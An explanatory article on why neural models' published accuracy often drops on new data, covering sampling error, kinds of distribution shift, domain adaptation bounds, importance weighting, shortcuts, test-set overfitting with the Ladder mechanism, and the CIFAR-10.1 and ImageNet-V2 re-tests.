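# Why the published accuracy of neural models often falls on newly collected data

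## What a published accuracy measures and why a re-test can differ

A neural model, or neural network, is a program whose output depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels on a collection of examples, such as chest X-rays labeled with a radiologist's diagnosis. Researchers who train a model usually publish its accuracy, the share of examples it classifies correctly among those not used in training. Others who test the model on data they collected themselves often get a lower accuracy.

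A drop in accuracy on new data is usually attributed to distribution shift, a difference between the process that produced the training data and the process that produced the new data. For example, a new hospital may use a different scanner or have older patients. The published accuracy may also have been too high, either by luck, because the researchers chose their model by its score on the test examples, or because information about those examples leaked into training. The people doing the re-test may also have built a somewhat different model, since papers leave out details. A drop from 95% to 85% is not enough by itself to distinguish these causes.

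### Training, validation and test sets

Researchers normally divide a dataset into three parts. They use the training set to fit the weights, the validation set to choose training settings such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) or when to stop, and the test set to measure the score they publish. Varoquaux and Colliot (2023), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models and Their Diagnostic Value*, tell researchers to put the test set aside before any other work on the data and to use it only at the end. Any choice that depends on a set of examples biases the score on those examples upwards. Even using the validation set to decide when to end training (early stopping) makes the validation score too optimistic to report.

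Scoring a model on held-out examples from the same collection it was trained on is an internal test. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, distinguish two quantities that people often confuse. The empirical error is the average error on the test examples at hand. The expected error is the average over an endless supply of examples from the same source. Readers want to know the expected error, but a paper reports the empirical error. The empirical error is a fair estimate of the expected error if the test data are independent of the model, the test examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution ("i.i.d."), and there are enough of them. Even then, the estimate holds only for future examples from that same distribution, so it may not hold at another hospital.

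One weakness of accuracy is that it depends on how common each answer is. In an example from Varoquaux and Colliot, 10 of 1,000 samples are cancers, so a program that always answers "no cancer" is 99% accurate. Medical papers therefore often report the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 at any prevalence (the share of cases that are positive), and a perfect ranking gives 1. But the AUC does not depend on the cut-off above which a case counts as positive. If a new scanner raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC don't change, but the accuracy at the old cut-off may fall a long way. Two groups can therefore test one model on the same new data and disagree about whether it held up because they chose different measures.

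### Sampling error

Suppose a model classifies 190 of 200 test X-rays correctly. Another 200 from the same source would have given a slightly different count. For an accuracy $\hat{p}$ on $n$ independent examples the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n},$$

which comes to 1.5 percentage points here. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% confidence interval, about 3 points either way. With 10,000 examples the interval is at most 1 point either way at any accuracy, as Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) calculate in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, and at 95% accuracy it is under half a point. Because the width shrinks with the square root of $n$, halving it takes four times as many examples.

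The formula is unreliable for small test sets. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated many small evaluations with known true accuracies. With 100 examples, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula also gives a model with every answer right an interval of zero width, as if there were no uncertainty about its accuracy. They recommend the Wilson interval, a correction that gives reasonable results even near 0% and 100%. For 190 correct answers out of 200, it runs from 91.0% to 97.3%.

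The range is wider when there are fewer examples. *Beyond Anatomy* (2026), a study of models that classify autism from brain scans, examines a reported accuracy of 95.0% on 60 people. If that means 57 correct answers, one more mistake would have lowered it to 93.3%, and the Wilson interval runs from 86.3% to 98.3%. Test sets of this size are common in medicine. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), André, Heitz and colleagues cite a survey of 2023 conference papers on outlining organs and tumours in scans, in which the median sample size was 62. Re-tests are often too small as well. Riley and colleagues, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (2024), judge that many external validation studies cannot give reliable answers for this reason.

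A re-test has its own sampling error, which adds to the uncertainty of the original test. If a model scores 95% on 200 examples and 90% on 200 new ones, the confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly zero to ten points, so chance alone could just about explain the drop. With 10,000 examples in each test, the interval for the same five-point drop is 4.3 to 5.7 points, and chance cannot plausibly explain it. A drop from 95% to 85% is larger than chance would normally produce, even with 200 examples in each test.

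These intervals reflect only the choice of test examples, and they assume the examples are independent. Five X-rays of one patient carry less information than X-rays of five patients, so counting them as five independent examples makes the interval too narrow. The intervals also treat the trained model as fixed. André and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about one trained model from uncertainty about the whole learning procedure, which includes the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), the training settings and the particular training set. Someone who downloads the published weights needs to consider only the first kind, while someone who trains the model again needs to consider both.

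The width of an interval also depends on the population it refers to. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute, separates "benchmark accuracy", on a fixed list of questions, from "generalized accuracy", on the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because the questions themselves are a sample. Two language models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing reliably in generalized accuracy.

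### Three ways to repeat a result

The simplest re-test is to rerun the authors' code on the authors' data. Distribution shift cannot cause a difference here, since the data are the same. A difference can still come from the random seed, the software versions or the hardware. *Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training* (Afzaal, Su and colleagues, 2025) points out that graphics processors introduce rounding errors when they run calculations in parallel. A matching result shows that the authors reported what their code produces, but not that the evaluation was sound, because rerunning the code also repeats any mistake in how they divided the data.

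Re-implementing a model means writing new code for it from the paper's description. If the new version is trained and tested on the original data and scores lower than the published model, new data cannot explain the drop. The likely reasons are a training setting the paper omitted, an error in one of the two programs, or an original run that scored unusually high by chance.

Only a test on new data can reveal distribution shift. An external test uses data from another place, time or team, while a rebuilt test set is collected by repeating the original procedure as closely as possible. In either case, the choice of model matters a good deal. Testing the original weights keeps the model constant. Retraining with the original code introduces a new random seed, and re-implementing the model requires researchers to fill in every detail the paper left out. A team that re-implements a model and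 tests it only on its own patients has therefore changed both the model and the data.

*What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviews 101 papers on the rigour of machine learning research. Of these, 16.8% dealt mainly with a different team rerunning the original code on the original data, and 15.8% dealt mainly with repeating work using different code, different data or both. Only 4.0% dealt mainly with running the original code on new data, which Raff and colleagues regard as one of the most glaring gaps in the field.

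"Validation" usually means tuning a model on the validation set in machine learning, but testing a finished model in medicine. *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2020) examined 201 papers on diagnosis from medical images and found that 58.7% used the word for tuning, 36.8% for testing and 4.5% for both. A "validated" accuracy may therefore be the score that the researchers tuned their model to raise.

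*A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" from six contexts and finds them incompatible. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, exchanged its definitions of the two words to match usage in other sciences, as *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023) recounts. Papers that followed its earlier definitions therefore use the words in the opposite senses from papers that followed its later ones. Here "reproduction" means an attempt to obtain a paper's result on the paper's own data, with or without the original code.

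### Kinds of distribution shift

Each input $x$, such as an X-ray, and its label $y$, such as "pneumonia", are drawn from a joint distribution $p(x, y)$, which can change. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines three kinds of shift by which parts of the distribution change and which stay fixed.

**Covariate shift** is a change in the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, while the relation between inputs and labels, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same at night, but the model had no night images to learn from.

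**Label shift** is a change in the prevalence of each class, $p(y)$, while the distribution of cases within each class, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. For example, an infection may become more common while its symptoms stay the same. This alone can change a model's accuracy. Varoquaux and Colliot describe a test that detects 99% of sick people and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones. Its accuracy is 94.5% where half the people are sick. Where one in a thousand is sick, its accuracy is 90.0%, and only about 1% of its positive results are correct. Label shift also changes what a given input implies, since a cough is more likely to mean infection during an epidemic. A classifier trained when a disease was rare will therefore underestimate how common it has become, as *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) explains.

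**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between input and label, $p(y \mid x)$, while the inputs stay the same. If a clinic lowers the blood pressure at which it diagnoses hypertension, some patients with unchanged readings get a new label. A model trained on the old labels is now wrong about these patients, and more data with the old labels would not help.

A model's accuracy can fall when the **mix of subgroups** changes, even if the new data contains no new types of case. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, note that models often do poorly on subgroups with few training examples. Suppose a model is 97% accurate on adults and 77% accurate on children. It scores 95% on a test set where one patient in ten is a child. If its accuracy on each group stays the same, it scores 87% at a clinic where half the patients are children. Reporting accuracy separately for each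 group would have revealed the lower accuracy on children that the 95% average hides.

Real datasets usually differ in more than one of these ways at once. A second hospital, for example, may have different scanners, sicker patients and stricter diagnostic rules.

### Splitting a drop into parts

Recht and colleagues, who built new test sets for two well-known collections of labelled photographs, give a way of writing down what a drop consists of. Let $S$ be the original test set and $D$ the distribution behind it, and let $S'$ and $D'$ be their new counterparts. The loss $L$ is the share of examples the model gets wrong, so accuracy is $1 - L$. Then

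$$L_{S'} - L_S = (L_D - L_S) + (L_{D'} - L_D) + (L_{S'} - L_{D'}).$$

The left side is the rise in error from the old test to the new one. The brackets on the right are, in order, the adaptivity gap, the distribution gap and the sampling gap. The equation always holds because the added terms cancel. When accuracy falls, the left side is positive, and each positive bracket contributes to the fall.

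The adaptivity gap is the difference between the published error and the error the same model would make on unlimited data from the original source. It includes test-set overfitting, which makes the published error too low because models or settings were chosen by their score on the test set. It also includes chance variation from sampling the original test set. The distribution gap is the effect of distribution shift alone. It involves no chance, so larger test sets do not reduce it. The sampling gap, which Recht and colleagues call the "generalization gap", is the chance variation from sampling the new test set, $S'$. Because nobody used $S'$ to develop the model, an ordinary confidence interval describes this variation.

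Nobody observes $L_D$ or $L_{D'}$, so the two measured error rates alone can't show how much of the gap comes from distribution shift. Suppose a model has 5% errors in the paper and 15% on new data. If its true error rates are 7% on the old distribution and 14% on the new one, distribution shift accounts for seven of the ten points. If they are 12% and 14%, the shift accounts for two points and the published score was inflated by seven. Recht and colleagues got further by testing many models of different ages, reasoning that later models owe more to repeated tuning on the same test set. They concluded that the distribution gap was the main cause in their case.

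Their equation assumes one model throughout. If the original authors tested model $f$ and a second team re-implemented it as $g$, there is a further term:

$$L_{S'}(g) - L_S(f) = \underbrace{[L_S(g) - L_S(f)]}_{\text{implementation gap}} + [L_{S'}(g) - L_S(g)].$$

The last bracket splits into the same three parts as before, now for $g$. The implementation gap is unusual because anyone with the original test set can measure it directly, by running $g$ on that set. Part of the gap may again be luck. If the published accuracy came from the best of several runs, a faithful copy with another random seed will tend to score lower.

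This term can be large. Recht and colleagues wrote their own version of Fisher vectors, an image classification method that predates the current neural ones, because no public code reached the published score. Their version scored 17% below the published figure on top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. If they had compared the published figure with their version's score on new photographs, this shortfall would have looked like distribution shift. Instead, they compared their version's scores on old and new images, so the shortfall was not included in the drop they measured.

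Leakage distorts the original score $L_S$, so it has no separate term. If the training and test sets both contain X-rays of the same patient, the model can get the test image right by matching features of that patient that are unrelated to the disease. The published error is then too low even if nobody tuned anything on the test set, and accuracy will fall even on new patients who resemble the old ones in every respect.

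## What theory predicts when the data change or a test set is reused

Even a large internal test cannot guarantee a model's accuracy on data from another source unless the two sources have some known relation. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves this for inputs that never occur in the old data. Suppose a team trains a model to detect pneumonia using only adults, and 40% of a new clinic's patients are children. In two possible worlds, the correct labels for adults are the same, but every child with pneumonia in one world is healthy in the other, and vice versa. The training data are identical in both worlds, so the team gets the same model. Each answer the model gives for a child is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its two error rates on children add up to 100%. In at least one world, it therefore gets at least half of the children wrong, which is at least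 20% of the clinic's patients, even if it scored perfectly on a million adults.

A guarantee therefore needs an assumption. The computer scientist Shai Ben-David and his co-authors worked out much of the theory of which assumptions are enough. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, starts from a strong one. Assume that the labels follow the same rule in both sources (covariate shift). For each possible input, divide its frequency in the old data by its frequency in the new data, and let $C$ be the smallest of these ratios. Then

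$$\text{new error} \le \frac{\text{old error}}{C},$$

because no mistake can become more than $1/C$ times as common as it was. Take the model from the previous section that was 97% accurate on adults and 77% on children. Children made up a tenth of the test set and half of the new clinic's patients, so $C = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ if the cases within each age group stay the same. The old error was 5%, so the new error can be at most 25%. It was in fact 13%. But if some kind of patient is a hundred times rarer in the old data than in the new, the limit becomes 500%, which is no limit at all.

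Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study three assumptions about two data sources: their inputs look alike, a single classifier of the chosen type does well on both, and the relation between inputs and labels is the same in both (covariate shift). They prove that if either of the first two is dropped, the remaining two cannot guarantee success for any algorithm that has no labels from the new source. The popular assumption of covariate shift is therefore not enough on its own.

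Even when a guarantee exists, it may require an impractical amount of data. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. One of their theorems assumes that covariate shift holds, that every input is at least half as common in the old data as in the new, and that the learner is given a small set of classifiers that includes a perfect one for the new data. Even then, reaching 90% accuracy with 90% confidence on black-and-white images of only 10 by 10 pixels can still take more than 800 trillion examples. This is a worst case in which labels follow no pattern across similar images. Real images have regularities that an algorithm can use, but the theorem does not assume them.

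### The Ben-David bound

The best-known bound comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let $H$ be the set of classifiers that training could produce, such as one network with every possible setting of its weights. For a task with two classes and any classifier $h$ in $H$,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(\text{old}, \text{new}) + \lambda.$$

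The term $\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h)$ is the classifier's expected error on the old source, which an internal test estimates.

The divergence $d$ measures, without using labels, how different the old and new inputs are, as far as classifiers in $H$ can detect. Any two classifiers from $H$ disagree on some fraction of the old inputs and some fraction of the new ones. Half the divergence is the largest gap between these two fractions over all possible pairs.

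The best joint classifier, $h^*$, is the classifier in $H$ with the smallest sum of errors on the old and new sources, and $\lambda$ is that sum. If two hospitals diagnose by different criteria, no single classifier does well at both, and $\lambda$ is large.

The bound holds because, on new data, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of $d$, they disagree at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ more often on new data than on old data. On old data, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most $\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h) + \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h^*)$ of the time. Adding these up gives the bound.

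To estimate the divergence, Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The estimate is zero if the classifier does no better than guessing. If it is right 75% of the time on equal numbers of each, half the divergence is at least 0.5. The bound then allows an error above 50%, worse than tossing a coin, even for a model that made no mistakes on the old data.

This happened in their own experiment, where they trained linear classifiers to label Amazon reviews of one type of product as positive or negative and tested them on clothing reviews. For classifiers trained on book or DVD reviews, the divergence term alone was well above one half. The estimate was still useful for ranking, since more distant product types gave higher errors on clothing.

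The full theorem also has a term for estimating the divergence from a limited sample. With the experiment's 1,600 word features and 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each source, this term is almost 10, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Ben-David and colleagues left it out. They also ignored $\lambda$, which they judged negligible for reviews because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for any product. Estimating $\lambda$ generally takes labelled data from the new source, and a team with enough of it can measure the new error directly.

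The bound is loose mainly because it covers the worst case. The pair of classifiers with the largest gap in disagreement may have nothing to do with the model in use. The inputs may have changed a great deal in ways that don't affect the model's answers, and the bound counts those changes in full.

One response is to train a network so that its internal features have similar distributions in both sources, which makes the divergence small. But this can raise $\lambda$. Suppose half the patients are sick at one hospital and 1% at another. If the features have the same distribution at both, any classifier that uses them labels the same share of patients sick at each hospital, so its error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 49%. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general lower bound on the joint error of such methods.

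More recent work replaces the worst case over all classifiers with a property of the model in use. Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, want to know whether a retrained model is a safe replacement for the old one. One step in their method bounds how much a fixed model's average loss can differ between two sources under covariate shift:

$$|\text{new loss} - \text{old loss}| \le L \times W.$$

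Here $L$ is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the input, and $W$ is the average distance the old inputs would have to move to become the new ones. If a model barely reacts to a change in brightness, its $L$ for that change is small, even if another classifier could easily detect the change.

Both quantities are hard to estimate. Anjidani and colleagues estimate $L$ from the model's sensitivity on held-out examples, usually taking the 99th percentile, so the guarantee holds only if no input makes the model more sensitive than that. The margin of error for $W$ shrinks very slowly when inputs have many features. With ten features, halving it can take about a thousand times as many examples. In the researchers' tests on synthetic data and images, the resulting scores rose and fell with the real loss of performance. As with the Amazon reviews, this supports using the scores to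 rank shifts more than to predict the size of a drop.

Zhao describes another recent approach, called testable learning. The algorithm receives labelled old data and unlabelled new data, and must either produce an accurate classifier or reject the new data as too different. This replaces an assumption about the new data with a check, though it doesn't make the bound tighter.

### Importance weighting

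Under covariate shift, a team with unlabelled new data can do better than a worst-case bound. Importance weighting gives each old example $x$ the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

so that examples typical of the new source count for more. The weighted average error on old data then equals the error on new data, on average over possible samples, because multiplying by $w(x)$ cancels the old frequency and puts the new one in its place.

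In the example of adults and children, each adult gets a weight of $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$ and each child a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$. The weighted accuracy is 87%, the same as the model's accuracy at the new clinic, and computing it requires no labels for the new X-rays. The estimate is less precise, though, because a test set of 200 has only 20 children, and they now determine half the result. The standard error rises from 1.5 points to 4.7.

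Researchers use importance weights to choose between models as well as to train them. Cross-validation, which repeats the split into training and test data several times and averages the scores, gives biased results under covariate shift. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a weighted version that corrects the bias.

Weighting cannot help with kinds of cases that the old data lack entirely. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, give the example of predicting heart failure from a dataset of only men, which no set of weights can make resemble the general population. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, extend the method to such cases by splitting the new data in two. They use weighted old examples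 for the part that the old data cover and validation examples from the new source for the rest.

Importance weighting can also fail when the training data cover the new data only thinly. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, by Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, reports a simulation in which the training data were spread 0.3 times as widely as the new data. The weighted classifier's error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training examples. Learning succeeded when the spread was 0.75 times as wide. With a narrow spread, the few training examples far from the centre must represent a large part of the new data, so they receive enormous weights and largely determine which classifier training selects.

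Cortes and colleagues prove that weighting works if the average of $w(x)^2$ is finite. For bell-shaped distributions like those in the simulation, the average is finite only if the training data are spread at least about 0.71 times as widely as the new data. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) notes that real data often fail to meet the finite-average condition.

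Weighting the training data can also hurt when coverage is good. Dockès and colleagues trained models on 90,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large health study, to predict who smokes, and tested them on people of a different age range. Weighting helped a simple linear model but made a more flexible one worse, because the flexible model had already learned the pattern for all ages and the weights only added noise. For a flexible model, such as a neural network, covariate shift with good coverage may cause little loss of accuracy even without weighting.

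A team also cannot always tell from its data whether weighting will help. In their work on impossibility theorems, Ben-David and colleagues present pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, even though weighting greatly improves the result on one and badly damages it on the other.

### A change in prevalence

Bounds are unnecessary when the exact change is known. Under label shift, the model's accuracy within each class stays the same and only the prevalence $\pi$ changes. Sensitivity is the share of sick people the model correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. Then

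$$\text{accuracy} = \pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi) \times \text{specificity}.$$

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%. On a test set where half the people are sick, its accuracy is 77.5%. In a screening programme where 1% are sick, the same model scores 60.4%, and the share of its positive results that are correct falls from 70% to 2.3%.

A shift in the other direction would raise the accuracy. If 90% of people were sick, it would be 91.5%. Only a model with equal sensitivity and specificity keeps the same accuracy at every prevalence.

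Such shifts are common because researchers often build datasets with similar numbers of sick and healthy people even when the disease is rare. Dockès and colleagues explain that a team can correct for this with Bayes' rule, without retraining the model. If the model gives a patient a 90% chance of disease, the odds are 9 to 1. Moving from a prevalence of 50% to one of 1% divides the odds by 99, so the corrected chance is 8.3%. The team needs only the new prevalence, which it can estimate from a fairly small labelled sample. The correction assumes that the model's probabilities were accurate on the old data and that the disease looks the same in the new data.

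### A shortcut that stops working

A model can lose far more accuracy when it relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the task is about. Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. A core feature $x$, such as the appearance of the lungs, follows a normal distribution with mean $y$ and variance 1. A shortcut $s$, such as a hospital's marker on the image, is also $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with the label 95% of the time, independently of $x$.

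Using the core feature alone, the best classifier predicts the sign of $x$ and is right 84% of the time. The best classifier that uses both features adds up the evidence from each. The evidence from $x$, measured in log-odds, is $2x$, and the evidence from the shortcut is $s \ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94s$. So it predicts the sign of

$$2x + 2.94\,s.$$

The shortcut usually decides the answer, since $x$ must be beyond 1.47 in the opposite direction to overrule it. When the shortcut agrees with the label, this classifier is right 99.3% of the time. When it disagrees, the classifier is right only 31.8% of the time. Its accuracy on new data depends on how often each case occurs:

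| How often the shortcut agrees with the label | Both features | Core feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (as in training) | 96% | 84% |
| 50% | 66% | 84% |
| 10% | 39% | 84% |

On an internal test, the classifier that uses the shortcut scores 12 points higher than one that uses the core feature alone. On new data it scores lower once the marker's agreement with the label falls below about 77%. Importance weighting of the inputs cannot correct this, because the probability of each label given the same input has changed. An image with $x = 0$ and a marker of $+1$ had a 95% chance of being positive in the old data, but has a 50% chance when agreement is 50%.

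The example also shows how loose the Ben-David bound is. Let $H$ be all linear classifiers on the two features, and let agreement fall to 50%. The old error is 4.0%. A classifier that uses only the core feature and one that uses only the shortcut give different answers on 19.3% of old examples and 50% of new ones, so half the divergence is at least 30.7 points. The lowest sum of old and new error for any single classifier in $H$ is 26.7%. The bound is therefore at least 61.4%, while the actual new error is 34%.

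Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, analyses a similar case in which both features are binary. Regularised logistic regression, a standard training method, produces a classifier that follows the shortcut whenever the shortcut is right more often than the core feature. Whether this does harm depends on the new data. In one simulation, the core feature is right 77.5% of the time, and the shortcut is right 90% of the time in training. Following the shortcut is still the better choice if it is right 85% of the time on new data, but the same classifier does worse than chance if the shortcut is right only 35% of the time.

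More training data of the same kind makes the problem worse. For a learner that picks whichever of the two features did better in training, Li's formula gives at least a 99% chance of choosing the shortcut with 600 examples. Zhao points out that data in which the shortcut's strength varies can help, because they make it possible to tell which feature is stable. A later section covers experiments on whether real networks learn such shortcuts.

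### Reusing one test set

How large test-set overfitting can get depends on whether researchers chose their models in advance.

Suppose they fix $k$ models before looking at any test scores. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far one model's score on $n$ examples is likely to stray from its true accuracy. Adding up the risk for all $k$ models gives

$$P(\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

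Setting the right side to 5% and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives an error bound that grows like $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. With 10,000 test examples, the bound is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million. Researchers can therefore evaluate a very large number of models on the same test set, as long as nobody uses earlier scores to design later models.

When they do use earlier scores, this calculation no longer applies. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how bad it can get by describing an attack on a machine learning competition. The competitor has to predict a list of hidden yes-or-no labels and sees a score after each submission. The attack goes as follows:

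1. Submit $k$ lists of random answers.
2. Keep those that scored 50% or better.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

Each kept list matches slightly more than half of the hidden labels by luck, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. The final score is too high by an amount that grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$. The table compares the majority vote with picking the best of $k$ random lists, for 4,000 hidden labels. The figures come from a normal approximation, and the true accuracy is 50% throughout.

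| Random lists submitted | Score of the best single list | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71% |

Honest researchers who keep every change that raises the test score and drop every change that lowers it also accumulate small gains from luck, even though they don't submit random answers.

### The Ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt propose a defence that limits what competitors learn from each score. The organiser chooses a step size, say one percentage point. If a new submission beats the best score released so far by more than the step, the organiser rounds its score to the nearest multiple of the step and releases it. Otherwise the competitor sees only the previous best score.

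This works because scores lie between 0% and 100%, so with a step of one point there can be only about a hundred improvements. Every other submission tells the competitor only that it failed to improve enough. That leaves relatively few possible histories of feedback, and hence few models that the competitor could have been led to submit. Blum and Hardt apply the calculation for models fixed in advance to all of these at once. With a well-chosen step, the error of the best score on the leaderboard grows at most like

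$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Ignoring constant factors, this bound is 0.12 for a thousand submissions and 0.13 for a million when there are 10,000 test examples. For the attack, $\sqrt{k/n}$ is 0.32 for a thousand and reaches 1 at ten thousand. The guarantee is still far from precise, and Blum and Hardt prove that no method can do better than $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. The Ladder is also limited to estimating the best accuracy so far, not the accuracy of every submission.

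They also give a version that sets its own step size by requiring each improvement to exceed the standard error of the difference between the two submissions. They tested it with 4,000 hidden labels. Under the attack, the ordinary leaderboard of Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, showed a strongly inflated score. The Ladder's score was off by no more than expected from the luckiest of $k$ random lists.

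They then replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on judging photo quality. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had, and the original leaderboard already showed little overfitting.

Competitors can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test set must grow in proportion to the number of accounts to keep the same precision. A public benchmark has a similar problem when many laboratories use it and read each other's results.

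Blum and Hardt suggest that the real competition showed so little overfitting because a researcher who ignores small differences, and checks only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, is in effect following the Ladder's rule. In theory, then, test-set overfitting can range from a fraction of a point to tens of points, depending on how people used the scores. Researchers have to collect a new test set to measure it on a real benchmark.

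## Rebuilt test sets: the same procedure, new examples

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of photographs that researchers had used to compare models for almost ten years. Every model they tested scored lower on the new images. If the new images had come from exactly the same distribution as the old ones, any drop larger than chance would have meant that the published scores were too high. But it is hard to be sure that the distributions are the same, and later work found that they differed for ImageNet.

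### How they rebuilt the tests

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 tiny images, 10,000 of them in the test set. Each image belongs to one of ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Its makers started from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that search engines had returned for about 75,000 keywords. They paid students to pick out pictures that clearly showed one of the ten classes.

Recht and colleagues went back to Tiny Images because it still held plenty of unused pictures. They found the keyword behind every CIFAR-10 image and kept the 25 most common keywords for each class, which together cover more than 95% of the dataset. The keywords matter because a class can contain an unexpected mix of images. The most common keyword for "airplane" is "stealth bomber", so a new test set full of passenger jets would have differed from the original.

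One researcher then did the students' job, looking at the existing CIFAR-10 images for each keyword and choosing about 9,000 similar candidates. A second researcher threw out unclear ones, as the original team had done. They drew 2,000 images from the rest, keeping the original mix of keywords and leaving out near-copies of anything already in CIFAR-10. They ran no model on the new images until the set was finished, so the models' mistakes could not influence the selection. The new test set is called CIFAR-10.1.

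ImageNet has 1,000 classes and much larger photographs. Most papers report accuracy on its validation set, so Recht and colleagues rebuilt that set. They collected photographs with upload dates similar to the originals' from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's makers had used. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw grids of 48 photographs and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share of workers who selected it is called its selection frequency.

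The grids also contained some original ImageNet photographs, which gave the researchers selection frequencies for the old test set. To build ImageNet-V2, they picked ten new photographs per class, 10,000 in total, so that the old and new selection frequencies matched.

### The drops

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet-V2. Sampling error is about one point on each new test, so it cannot explain drops of this size. The table gives some of the results.

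| Model | Test | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best CIFAR-10 model | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| Random features (older, not deep) | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| Best ImageNet model | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| AlexNet (2012) | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

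The best ImageNet model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90% on the new photographs, about what the winning systems scored five years earlier. But the models' ranking hardly changed. That model came third, nearly tied with the new leader, and AlexNet kept its place near the bottom.

The old score also predicted the new one closely. With accuracies in percent, the fitted lines are

$$\text{new} = 1.69 \times \text{old} - 72.7 \quad \text{(CIFAR-10)},$$

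$$\text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2 \quad \text{(ImageNet)}.$$

On the line fitted to the CIFAR-10 results, a model with 90% accuracy on the old test set gets 79.4% on the new one, and a model with 95% gets 87.9%. A 5-point improvement on the old images therefore corresponds to about 8.5 points on the new ones. A later section discusses why the relationship is linear.

### What the slopes can rule out

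The slopes were 1.69 and 1.11, and the newer models, which had the most opportunity to overfit, tended to lose the least accuracy. If part of their lead had come from longer tuning on the same test images, that part would have disappeared on new images, and the slope would have been below 1. If all recent progress had been test-set overfitting, the line would have levelled off.

Recht and colleagues point out a gap in this argument. If test-set overfitting had added the same five points to every published score, the whole line would sit five points lower, with the same slope and ranking. Detecting an equal drop for every model requires new test data known to come from the original distribution, such as images that the benchmark's makers collected at the start and kept hidden. Recht and colleagues knew of no such images for either benchmark.

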